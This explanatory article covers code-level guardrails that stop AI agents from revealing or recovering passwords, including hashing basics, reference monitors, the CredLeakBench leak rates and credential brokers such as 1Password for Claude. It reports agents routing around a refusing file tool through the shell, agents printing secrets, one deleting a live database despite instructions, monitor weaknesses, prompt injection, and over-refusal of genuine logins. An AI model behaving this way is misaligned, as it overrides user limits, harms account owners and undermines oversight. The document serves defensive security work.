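# Code-level guardrails against exposing or decrypting passwords in AI systems

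## Passwords, encryption and the software around a model

A code-level guardrail is a restriction that ordinary software enforces on an AI system, regardless of how developers trained the model or what anyone types to it. A password guardrail is meant to keep the system from showing a password to someone who has no right to it, or decrypting one for them.

The other common approach is training, in which developers adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers its responses depend on, until it usually declines to reveal other people's passwords. A trained model can still reveal one if the request is reworded. A guardrail in code controls what the surrounding program will fetch, run or display. If that program has no access to the password file, it cannot leak the file, whatever text the model produces.

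Whether a given restriction helps depends on both the recent software that lets a language model take actions and the much older techniques for storing passwords.

### One request, there and back

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI helpdesk assistant, and someone types "what is Dana's password?" The question goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, passes text to it and carries out the actions specified in its output. The harness adds the question to the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. The context usually also includes system instructions, tool descriptions, outside data and earlier messages, according to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Here it might include an instruction to help staff with account problems and a description of a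 tool that looks up an account by user name.

The model only takes that text in and puts text out. It has no memory between calls and no way to open a database, a limit that Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) includes in its definition of "model". It can produce a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Here the tool call would contain the name of the lookup tool and a short record with "dana" in it.

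The harness reads the tool's name and argument from the tool call, queries the database and gets back Dana's row. It then sends the model a second request containing the original messages, the tool call and the result. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the result as a small record that includes the identifier of the call it answers. If the model responds with another tool call, the harness repeats the cycle. Otherwise, it displays the response to the user.

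A model and its harness working together on a task make up an agent, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word in the same sense. Hugging Face notes that some people use "harness" for everything except the model, while others treat the instructions and tool descriptions separately as "scaffolding". The broad sense is more useful for guardrails because a restriction can sit anywhere in the software around the model.

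Because of the round trip, the harness receives a tool call before acting on it, so a program can check the call against a rule and refuse to run it. The company can add such a check before the database lookup because its own application runs the lookup. Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, including web search and code execution. With those, the customer's application usually sees the call only after it has finished, which is too late to block it.

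The result a tool returns matters as much as the request sent to it. The model receives only the tool's description and the result the harness sends, not the tool's code. Anything the harness sends becomes part of the context and, because each new request repeats the earlier messages, stays there for later steps unless the harness removes it. If Dana's row contains a readable password, the model's next output can contain it too. At that stage, only the model's training or a filter on its output can keep the password from reaching the user.

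A harness can avoid this by keeping data out of the context. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can store the results of a database query and read only parts of them, which saves space in the context. A broker applies the same idea to secrets. It is a trusted program that uses a password on an agent's behalf without showing it to the agent.

The model's reply is poor evidence of what the system did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may write that it has booked a flight when the real test is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, a helpdesk model could write a refusal after the harness has fetched Dana's row.

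### What the database holds

Whether that row contains a readable password depends on how the login system's developers chose to store passwords, quite possibly years before the AI was added.

A login page must check that the password someone types matches the one they chose at registration. As Hunt explains in *We Didn't Encrypt Your Password, We Hashed It. Here's What That Means*, the website never needs the original password back to do this. A well-run site therefore stores a hash, a fixed-length value computed from the password by a function designed to be impractical to reverse. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* calls this property "one-way", meaning that it is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output. The same input always gives the same output, so the site can hash whatever the user types and compare the result with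 the stored hash. In Hunt's example, an old function called MD5 turns the password "P@ssw0rd" into 161ebd7d45089b3446ee4e0d86dbcf92, and it would also turn an entire blog post into 32 characters.

Encryption scrambles data so that whoever holds the right key can restore it. The key is a value that controls the scrambling and unscrambling, and symmetric encryption uses the same key for both. A website that encrypted its passwords would have to keep the key where its login server could reach it. Two NIST specialists, Andrew Regenscheid and John Kelsey, pointed out in Route Fifty's *Why salted hash is as good for passwords as for breakfast* (2013) that a thief who steals the encrypted passwords might steal the key as well. In 2013, attackers compromised 153 million accounts at Adobe, which had encrypted its customers' passwords with its own method. Provos (2023) writes in *Bcrypt at 25* that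 the passwords were easier to recover partly because Adobe had used encryption instead of proper hashing.

Plain hashing also has a weakness, because two people with the same password get the same hash. Anyone can hash a list of common passwords once and reuse the results to look up matches. Hunt searched the web for the MD5 value above and found sites that listed the password beside it. The remedy is a salt, a random, non-secret value that is different for each account and is hashed along with the password. Identical passwords then produce different hashes, so a ready-made list is useless.

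A salt doesn't slow down guessing, and old hash functions are very fast. Slow hashing uses a function designed to take longer to compute. A person logging in waits a fraction of a second, but someone testing millions of guesses faces that delay for each one. Provos and David Mazières built this into bcrypt, a 1997 password-hashing function with a setting that administrators can raise to make it slower as computers improve. Hunt estimates that bcrypt is tens of millions of times slower than functions like MD5.

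One of the bcrypt records that Hunt prints shows how the pieces sit together:

`$2y$10$5sqOeY.NDcW8vkr47BIG..PeSddwTT/Z8z0MwvF/92NSSh3UsxA.u`

The "2y" identifies the version of the function, and the 10 sets how much computation the hash takes. The next 22 characters are the salt, and the last 31 are the hash. If Dana's employer follows good practice, the helpdesk's query can return only a string like this. The correct answer to "what is Dana's password?" is then that the company has no record of it and can only check whether a password someone enters is correct.

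NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the current rules for US government systems. The volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, gives the binding requirements in its chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*. Whoever checks passwords must salt and hash them with a suitable scheme that takes the password, a salt and a cost factor as inputs. The salt must be at least 32 bits long, and the system stores it next to the hash. The cost factor should be as high as the service can handle and should rise over time. NIST also recommends an additional step that uses a secret key, which the organisation must store apart from the hashes and should keep in protected hardware. Somebody who steals only the hashes then has no practical way to guess the passwords.

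*Best practices for SASL password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, is stricter than NIST in places. It sets the minimum salt at 16 bytes, four times NIST's figure, and suggests making hashing slow enough to add about a quarter of a second to a login. The draft recommends Argon2, which also uses a lot of memory for each guess, for new systems and bcrypt for older ones. It forbids servers to support any login method that requires storing passwords in recoverable form.

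A password manager cannot follow that last rule. It must encrypt passwords rather than hash them, because its owner needs the original password to log in somewhere else. Whited likewise allows programs on the user's side of a connection to keep a password in an encrypted store if they need the original. When an agent has to log in to an outside website with a password, some program acting for it must also be able to recover the original.

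The key to such a store often comes from another password. *Password hashing*, part of the documentation for the widely used cryptography library libsodium, describes using slow hashing both to check passwords and to derive encryption keys from them, for instance to encrypt a disk. Password managers commonly derive a key from a master password this way. The same slow function can therefore protect both Dana's website login and the vault on Dana's laptop, although nobody can turn the website's stored hash back into the password, while the master password decrypts everything in the vault.

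### Three ways to get a readable password back

People use "decrypting a password" and "reversing the encryption" to describe very different operations. All are forms of password reversal, which means getting a readable password from its stored form, but they differ in what a person or program needs in order to recover the password.

An encoding rewrites data in another alphabet, usually so that it can pass through a system that accepts only certain characters, and anyone who has the encoded text can reverse it. Base64, a very common encoding, turns "foobar" into "Zm9vYmFy", and any programmer can turn it back with a standard function. Josefsson (2006) warns in *Base-N Encodings*, the technical standard for the method, that it hides passwords from view but provides no "computational confidentiality". The standard describes a user who copies out a network exchange to report an unrelated fault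 and reveals a password, unaware that the encoding doesn't protect it. Language models can often decode short Base64 strings while writing a reply, without a tool call, so the harness has no action to refuse.

Decryption requires the encrypted text and either the key or access to a program that holds the key and will use it on request. Without either, sound modern encryption yields nothing useful. With the key, decryption is certain and quick, and a single key may decrypt a whole collection. Hunt draws this contrast in discussing a breach at the storytelling site Wattpad, which had hashed its users' passwords with bcrypt. If Wattpad had encrypted the passwords instead and the thieves had obtained the key, they could have read all of them at once.

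A password hash has no decryption key, so an attacker has to guess the password. The attacker hashes a likely password with the same salt and work factor, then checks whether the result matches. This requires a copy of the hash and its salt (normally kept in the same file), a list of candidate passwords and computing time. If the organisation has added the keyed step that NIST recommends, the attacker also needs that secret key.

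Whether guessing succeeds depends largely on the user's password. Wattpad accepted any password of six characters or more. Hunt tested a small list of common passwords against a sample of the site's bcrypt hashes and recovered "iloveyou", from the record printed above, and "wattpad". Slow hashing didn't protect those two users, because an attacker would try their passwords within the first few guesses. A long random password would probably have resisted guessing. NIST now requires at least 15 characters when a password is the only proof of identity and eight when there is a second one. It also requires services to reject any password on a list of common or compromised ones.

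An attacker without a copy of the hash can still guess passwords at the login page, but the website can count failed attempts, and NIST requires it to limit them. That limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has stolen a copy of the hash and tests guesses on their own computer. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* estimates that attackers can compute many billions of hashes per second this way.

In the helpdesk example, the company's software can block the lookup on Dana's account, keep the key to an encrypted store on a machine the agent cannot reach, and block the agent from starting a password-guessing program on the company's computers. It can do much less about a Base64 string that is already in the context, and it cannot stop a person who has taken the hashes home and can work on them without AI. The remaining questions are which kinds of password reversal the software around a model can prevent,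 and whether it can stop a curious colleague, an agent following instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, or someone prepared to keep trying with other tools.

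## What makes a restriction part of the code

Suppose the company behind the helpdesk assistant wants to enforce the rule that the assistant never gives out Dana's password. The company could choose a model that its developer trained to refuse such requests, write the rule into the assistant's instructions, have a second model check for violations, or require an employee to approve each lookup. It could also change the harness so that the lookup fails.

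Only the change to the harness is clearly a code-level guardrail, because the other four depend on the judgment of a model or a person. All five may look alike in a demonstration, because Dana's password stays on the server each time, but they differ when someone rewords the request or when someone with access to the settings tries to remove the protection.

### Protections that depend on judgment

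A trained refusal can fail when someone rewords the request, because the model's weights determine anew for each reply whether it refuses. Users have no setting to turn the refusal off, but the developer, or anyone else with a copy of the weights, can change it by retraining the model. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, describes such training as effective but not guaranteed to work.

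An instruction in the prompt is easier to remove than a restriction in code, because whoever runs the assistant can delete the line. It usually appears in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places in the context before the user's messages. The model still decides what to do, and the instruction is one piece of text among others in the context, including whatever the user types.

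Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested models on 500 invented scenarios in which the system prompt contained a password, a confidential fact and an instruction to reveal the fact only to users who supplied the password. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld both from every user who asked plainly without the password. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in a standard text urging the model to ignore such rules, it withheld them only 40.4% of the time. GPT-4o never revealed either to users without the password, but the wrapper reduced the share of users with the correct password who got the fact from 83.4% to 37.8%. Both models are old, but comparing a typed password with a stored one takes only a line of ordinary code, and no wording around the password affects the comparison.

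Newer models follow written rules better, though not reliably. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to provoke them when its prompt contained no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was included.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and contrasts it with hard enforcement, which is deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rule always gets the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. An access rule on the database could have rejected the command.

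A classifier is a separate trained model that labels a request or action, and software then acts on the label. Wording can still affect the result because the classifier computes the label from text, but an attacker has to get past two models. The operator of the harness chooses whether the classifier runs and how readily it blocks.

Human approval leaves the decision to a person, who sees only what the harness displays. That person may approve a harmful action because its description looks harmless or because they are tired. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts are probably for routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw a dangerous command disguised as a routine prompt. The testers caught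 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier that now replaces manual review by default caught 89%. Users can often turn approval off. Claude Code has an option that disables every prompt, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as unsafe in most situations.

Code can require an approval, but that doesn't make the approval a good one. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker that confirms an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs. The checker does not guarantee that the reviewer judged correctly.

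With a coded rule, the harness checks the tool call against a policy. The helpdesk's policy might let only the security team look up another employee's account. The way a colleague of Dana's words the request then makes no difference, provided the harness takes the colleague's identity from the company login. If the model fills in a "requester's role" field instead, wording matters again because it can influence what the model enters. Whoever administers the harness can remove the rule, and on a privately owned computer that may be the user.

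In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) checked each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Across five models, agents without the check executed at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it executed none. In a separate test, the check reduced the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which hostile text steers the agent, from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still worked presumably used calls that the policy allowed.

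### When the action does not exist

The strongest restriction leaves no decision about whether to release a password. The company could replace the general account lookup with a tool that returns only a name, a department and whether the account is locked. A second tool could send a reset link to the address on file. No request can then make the harness return a password field, because neither tool fetches one. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends listing the permitted tools for each task and blocking all outbound channels once an agent has read confidential material.

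The same approach works for what an agent can read. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which Chrome leaves out parts of a web page that come from sites unrelated to the task. The model never receives that text, so instructions planted there cannot affect it. The first version of this design used a simpler list that covered only the sites where the agent may act. Chrome also keeps saved passwords away from the model.

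An action is impossible only if every route to it is closed. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell (the general command line). In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. Similarly, removing the helpdesk's lookup tool achieves little if the agent also has an open connection to the database.

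Li and colleagues also found that none of the three harnesses stopped a program from reading secrets, such as access keys, held by another program of the same user. When the researchers asked for such a secret, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in all five runs and the agent in Claude Code printed it in four of five. The agent in Gemini CLI masked it every time. All three products ran the same model, and no code required the masking. Someone watching only Gemini CLI could easily have mistaken the model's behavior for a guardrail in the code.

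### Anderson's three conditions

The usual test of whether a check deserves trust is much older than language models. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then, computer security had mostly meant keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel assumed that an attacker might already have a legitimate account and be able to run programs.

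It recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is effectively a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for a reference monitor. First, every access must pass through it, because any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. Second, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, or they could disable it. Third, it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly in every case.

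A Honeywell computer of the time fell short because its hardware, which confined each user's program to its own area of memory, suspended that check while the operating system worked on the user's behalf, for instance to read or write data. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Test attackers had also broken into it several times.

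Anderson was sceptical of such test attacks as evidence of safety. If the testers fail to get in, nobody knows how secure the system is. In the experiment by Sam and colleagues, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a perfect record on plain requests, but this did not show how it would respond to the same requests inside a different text.

An agent's harness can come much closer to Anderson's standard. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each call against four layers of fixed rules, any of which can block the call. The program runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot edit the rules, and developers can test each layer in isolation. The claim that no call can bypass the program holds only if the installation has no other path to the tools, and the shell commands in Gemini CLI show how easily an installation can have one.

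Even a perfect reference monitor relies on a separate mechanism to identify the user. Anderson's concept excludes identification, physical security and the protection of communication lines. If a thief logs in to the helpdesk with a security officer's account, the monitor will approve the thief's lookup.

### A system prompt, a second model and a classifier

The line "never reveal passwords" in a system prompt fails all three conditions, as Li and colleagues point out. The model may not follow it, so it doesn't control every access. The text it is supposed to govern is in the same context and can override it. Its effect depends on the workings of a large neural network, so nobody can verify it in advance.

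Chrome's User Alignment Critic is a harder case. This separate model, built with Google's Gemini, reviews each action the browsing agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot influence it directly. After a veto, the agent gets feedback and can make a new plan, or return control to the user if its plans keep failing.

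According to Parker, every proposed action goes through the critic, which satisfies the first condition. Whether the design meets the second is less certain, because the agent that proposes the action has read the web page, and a page that misleads the agent can still affect what the critic receives. The critic also falls short on verification, since nobody can inspect its weights and list everything it will veto. Li and colleagues give such arrangements only partial credit for verifiability. Chrome's code can ensure that a vetoed action doesn't run, but the critic has to be trained to veto the right actions and tested to measure how well it does so.

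Some of the checks around the critic are ordinary rules. Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks. It also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data out.

Software that blocks actions based on a classifier's verdict also combines code with a model's judgment. Chrome runs a classifier on each page to look for prompt injection, and stops actions based on content the classifier flags. The blocking is a code-level guardrail because the agent's model does not control it, but the verdict is a trained model's estimate. Anthropic's screening of cybersecurity requests works the same way.

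Code also determines what happens when the classifier fails. Li and colleagues fed five kinds of faulty reply, including empty ones and dropped connections, to the model-based monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Both products blocked the action every time. However, both monitors read action text written by the agent, and Codex CLI stored its monitor's verdict in a file that the agent could change. The researchers didn't test whether either monitor could be tricked into approving something harmful.

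### CredLeakBench

An agent can also give away a password by typing it into the wrong website. *CREDLEAKBENCH* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when the choice is left to the model. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks and health providers, and gave agents made-up passwords and personal records to use on simulated web pages. Half the scenarios in the two main tests involved phishing, where a deceptive page collects logins. Each had a matching scenario with the genuine site, so an agent that refused everything would also do badly. The researchers counted leaks from records of what the agents submitted rather than from the agents' own reports.

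They used eight kinds of deception in equal numbers, including misspelled addresses, addresses that belonged to a different service, and the correct address without HTTPS, which encrypts web connections.

In the first test, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. All seven models leaked in some of the phishing cases: Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.2%, Gemini 3.6 Flash in 40.6%, GPT-5-mini in 45.8% and GPT-5.6-luna in 49.9%. The two models with downloadable weights leaked more often, Qwen3.5-9B in 66.5% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 76.7%. No model failed to complete more than 13.7% of the genuine logins.

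In the second test, the agent had to sort an inbox, and nobody asked it to log in to anything. Every model leaked less but also left more genuine account requests undone. Opus 4.8's leak rate dropped to 1.8%, while its failure rate on genuine requests rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Some of that restraint seems reasonable in an agent told only to sort email.

The user's wording made a large difference. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 59.9% with a neutral request to 9.4% when users told the agent to check the address before logging in, but the share of genuine logins it left undone rose from zero to 46.9%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leak rate fell from 56.2% to 18.8%, and it still completed every genuine login. In the inbox test, the five closed models completed at most 4.2% of genuine requests when the wording was cautious.

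Domain verification worked better. The researchers gave agents each service's official domain, the name at the core of its web address, and told them to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. The table shows the results when the user had asked for a login.

| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Leaks, domain verification | Genuine logins undone, no guidance | Genuine logins undone, domain verification |
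|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

The instruction mentioned only the domain, so an agent that followed it exactly would still send a password to the correct address over an unencrypted connection. Those cases make up 12.5% of the phishing scenarios, which is exactly Sonnet 5's remaining leak rate and close to Opus 4.8's. The two Claude models may therefore have followed the rule almost perfectly and leaked passwords because the rule was incomplete. Software that checked only the domain would have leaked them in the same cases.

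For the inbox test, Ahmed and colleagues also added a "vault policy" to the system prompt, instructing agents to enter personal data only on an account's official domain, matched exactly, and to go there themselves if a message asked for action. Compared with no guidance, the policy reduced GPT-5.6-luna's leaks from 43.8% to 12.5% and its undone requests from 87.5% to 40.6%. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leaks fell from 16.7% to 6.2%, but its undone requests rose from 31.2% to 87.5%. Opus 4.8's leaks rose from zero to 3.1%. Although the policy is strictly worded, they describe it as "a behavioral instruction, not a technically enforced restriction", and the agent could still submit any password to any page.

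The technically enforced version would be a program that holds the passwords and releases each one only to listed HTTPS addresses. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test one, but their definitions imply the result. They count a destination as authorised only if it is the service's official address with a valid HTTPS connection, and every phishing page in the benchmark fails that requirement. The program would therefore withhold passwords from all of them, however the user or the page worded the request, and nothing in its rule would block a genuine login.

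Each account needs its own list of allowed login addresses, because a single list for all accounts would let one service's password go to another service's site. The program must also cover the identity and payment details that some of the fake pages requested. The passwords must be kept out of the agent's context, because an agent that has them there, as the agents in the benchmark did, could send them out by another route, such as an email reply. Companies change their login addresses and use outside login providers, so a real list would sometimes be wrong.

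Blocking a fake page doesn't complete the user's task. In another test, a phishing message accompanied a real unpaid bill or account problem, and the genuine address was in the agent's records or an earlier email. The best model, GPT-5-mini, logged in at the right site without leaking in only 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it also never logged in at the right site.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

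A list of addresses works because "official site" has an exact definition, which many other restrictions lack. Baracaldo notes that software can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, whereas enforcing a ban on hateful speech requires a model trained to recognise such speech. Even the best available enforcement of such policies sometimes makes mistakes.

Permission to act can be just as hard to define. *Kairos* (2026) argues that whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify beforehand, so a yes-or-no monitor will either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. For example, a security team member who is allowed to reset passwords might ask the helpdesk assistant to reset Dana's and mention wanting to read Dana's private messages. A rule based on job roles would allow the reset, whereas a well-trained model might notice the problem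 and refuse.

Trained behaviour also makes up for checks that developers forgot. Li and colleagues tested what happens when someone edits a file while an agent is working on it. Most of the tools would overwrite the other person's changes, but the changes survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model because the agent either read the file again or added its text to the end.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* proposes a design in which a fixed-rule monitor provides the guarantee and a person decides what the monitor cannot, such as whether a report's content is acceptable. Model-based filters supplement the monitor. In one comparison, adding them cut the attack success rate from 3.9% to 0.3% but did not improve the worst case. The filters' value also has to be measured again for each new model, while the monitor's guarantee is a list of permitted actions that stays the same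 when the company replaces the model.

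## Letting an AI use a password it cannot read

An agent can log in to a website without reading the password if a broker enters it outside the agent's control. If the password never enters the model's context or a file or program the agent can open, the model cannot reveal it, however someone words the request.

Credentials include passwords and the long random keys and tokens that programs use to identify themselves. Anthropic applies the same principle to the sandbox, the closed-off environment where an agent's programs run. A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or unexpected behavior by the model.

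### Secrets within an agent's reach

Many companies still leave credentials where their agents can read them. In the six months to July 2026, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, tested agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four faults that recurred in the agents the team exploited: secrets in readable form, missing limits on who could use the agent, tools that could run any program, and unrestricted network access.

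Ordinary security advice probably explains some of the exposed secrets. The advice is to pass keys to a program as environment variables, which are settings held in memory, instead of writing them to disk. That works when only the company's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands there can read the keys too. Command-line tools add to the problem by saving login tokens in predictable places. The team found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and the saved history of typed commands.

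Blocking the agent's network access, which NVIDIA recommends, makes it harder to send a secret off the machine, but the agent can still reveal it in the chat. The block made the testers' attacks slower and less reliable, yet they still led agents, through a series of small steps, to display several secrets. A company cannot close the chat without making the agent useless. Some of the agents held one employee's credentials but were open to any authorised user on the internal network, so a colleague could have tried the same thing.

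Secrets also reach the context without an attack. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and small programs that people install to give an agent a new ability. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026, then searched them for suspicious text and code, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in a sandbox with a Claude Code agent and fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace a leak to the skill responsible. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material it read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

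The researchers confirmed 520 leaking skills, about 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate problems. The reviewers judged 437 of the skills careless and 83 malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked mainly when the researchers added the hostile instruction, and the other 200 leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs.

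Exposure through printed output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, or 73.5%. Developers often print a value to the screen while testing a program, and they sometimes forget to remove the line. This used to do little harm, because on an ordinary computer only the person at the keyboard sees the result. An agent's harness captures everything a program prints and adds it to the context, where the model can repeat it to anyone who asks. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that gave access to the user's account.

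Another 107 skills had credentials written directly into their code, in one case disguised only by Base64 encoding. Developers fixed 91.6% of these cases after the researchers reported them, but more than 50 independent copies of the skills still contained the old secrets. The only real fix for a credential leaked this way is to cancel it and issue a new one.

The 3.1% figure applies to skills on one marketplace, and popular skills may be better or worse than average. The researchers also put the fake credentials where the skills could reach them, though in ways that developers commonly do. Chen and colleagues recommend that harnesses remove recognisable credentials from program output before adding it to the context. Such a filter has to recognise every secret in every format, a problem a broker avoids by keeping the secret out of the program.

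### 1Password for Claude, step by step

The password manager 1Password works as a broker of this kind for Anthropic's Claude. Its maker had explained the reasoning a year earlier in *The security principles guiding 1Password's approach to AI* (DePriest, 2025). These principles rule out putting raw credentials into a model's context and require fixed rules, not a model, to decide on access. The user should also approve access in a window drawn by the operating system or 1Password, because a model could describe one request in the chat while the user was granting another.

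1Password for Claude launched on 16 July 2026, according to *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials* (Dent, 2026). Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paying Claude users on Macs. It handles user names, passwords and one-time codes. Digital Trends' *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys* notes that at launch it didn't support passkeys or buttons such as "Sign in with Google".

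Suppose Dana asks Claude to change a delivery date on a shop's website, which requires a login. 1Password's security documentation describes what happens next, starting with a step Dana has to complete only once.

The Claude desktop app must first pair with the 1Password desktop app. 1Password verifies that the requesting program is Claude by checking the program's code signature, a cryptographic mark that lets the operating system check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it. The signature must be valid, the app must be on 1Password's list of trusted partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified Apple developer team. 1Password rejects requests from any other process. If the checks succeed, Dana confirms the pairing for one account.

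Each time Claude starts a new agent session, 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every later request must include proof that the sender holds those keys, so another extension in Dana's browser that tries to contact 1Password's extension gets nothing without them. The keys also separate Claude's own sessions, so an agent working on something else cannot see a login that Dana approves for the delivery task.

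At the shop's login page, the agent sends a request that describes the task and may include a short reason. 1Password treats this text as unverified. It uses the text to search for matching logins and displays it as plain text, so a request cannot be made to look like one of 1Password's own windows. The desktop app then shows a prompt with the matching login selected. Dana can approve it, choose another or refuse, and confirms the choice with biometrics such as a fingerprint.

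The desktop app sends the approved login over an encrypted connection to 1Password's browser extension, which keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. The extension fills the login only into a page that matches a website saved with it. Ordinary code performs this address check, which the agents in CredLeakBench often failed to make.

While 1Password fills in the login form, the password has to be readable on the page, so Claude stops reading and tracking the page. 1Password enters the password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. The form is normally gone by the time Claude starts reading again. If the submission fails, 1Password clears every value it entered before it reports the failure. Otherwise, a network error could leave the password in the form for Claude to read when it resumed.

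Claude receives only the login's title, user name and saved websites, and whether the attempt succeeded. The extension deletes its copy when the agent signals that the task is complete or the browser closes, or after nine hours if neither has happened. While an agent controls a browser tab, 1Password removes its usual suggestions and buttons from that tab so the agent cannot click them to get a login that Dana hasn't approved.

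The pause during the fill presumably happens in Claude's software, not 1Password's. If so, the user has to trust Claude's harness to stop reading at the right moment, although the model does not control the pause.

1Password names four risks that it accepts. An attacker with administrator rights on the Mac, or one whose code runs under the user's own account, can interfere with the protections. After pairing, 1Password relies on the Claude app to report its sessions accurately, so a compromised app could send false requests, though Dana would still have to approve each one. The website and any script running on the page can read a submitted password. 1Password also cannot control what the agent does after signing in. In Dana's case, the agent could cancel the order instead of changing its date.

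The protection therefore relies heavily on human approval, and people approve requests carelessly, as Anthropic's test with disguised commands showed. 1Password's prompt has an advantage over the ones in that test because it covers one recognisable thing, a login for a named account. A person who asked for a delivery change might well notice a request for a bank login. However, 1Password is now extending the service to other agents, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and dots, and how often users have to approve access may differ between agents.

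A broker that serves many customers is also an attractive target. In November 2026, an attacker took over a 1Password employee's account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, copied source code and pushed malicious code to the company's servers. That code downloaded customers' names, email addresses and account details, according to Help Net Security's *1Password breached through hijacked employee GitHub account, customer names and emails stolen* (2026). 1Password says the attacker never had access to customers' vault contents, and that the company doesn't hold the passwords and secret keys that open the vaults. A company that kept those keys on the same servers as the vaults could have lost the contents of every vault in such an attack.

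### Saved passwords in Chrome

Chrome's browsing agent uses a similar arrangement. Parker explains that the agent's model has no direct access to the passwords in Google Password Manager, and that the agent asks the user to confirm before Chrome signs in to a site with one of them. Google makes the browser, the agent and the password store, so Chrome doesn't need to pair separate companies' apps, but a user who distrusts Google's agent has no second company checking its requests.

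Unlike 1Password's safeguards, Chrome's also continue after the login. Under the full design, information from sites the agent may read can go only to sites where it may also click and type, so an agent that has read Dana's bank statement could not type the balance into an unrelated forum. Parker is more cautious about purchases and messages, saying only that the agent "will try to" pause and get permission first. Chrome's code can detect when it is about to fill in a saved password, but detecting whether a click on a shop's page completes a purchase is harder.

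### CapSeal

Agents often need credentials for more than web forms. A program usually identifies itself to an online service with an API key, a long random string that it sends with each request. To run commands on a remote computer, it commonly uses SSH, a protocol with its own keys. Anyone who gets a copy of such a key can usually use it from another machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and outside services, in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens.

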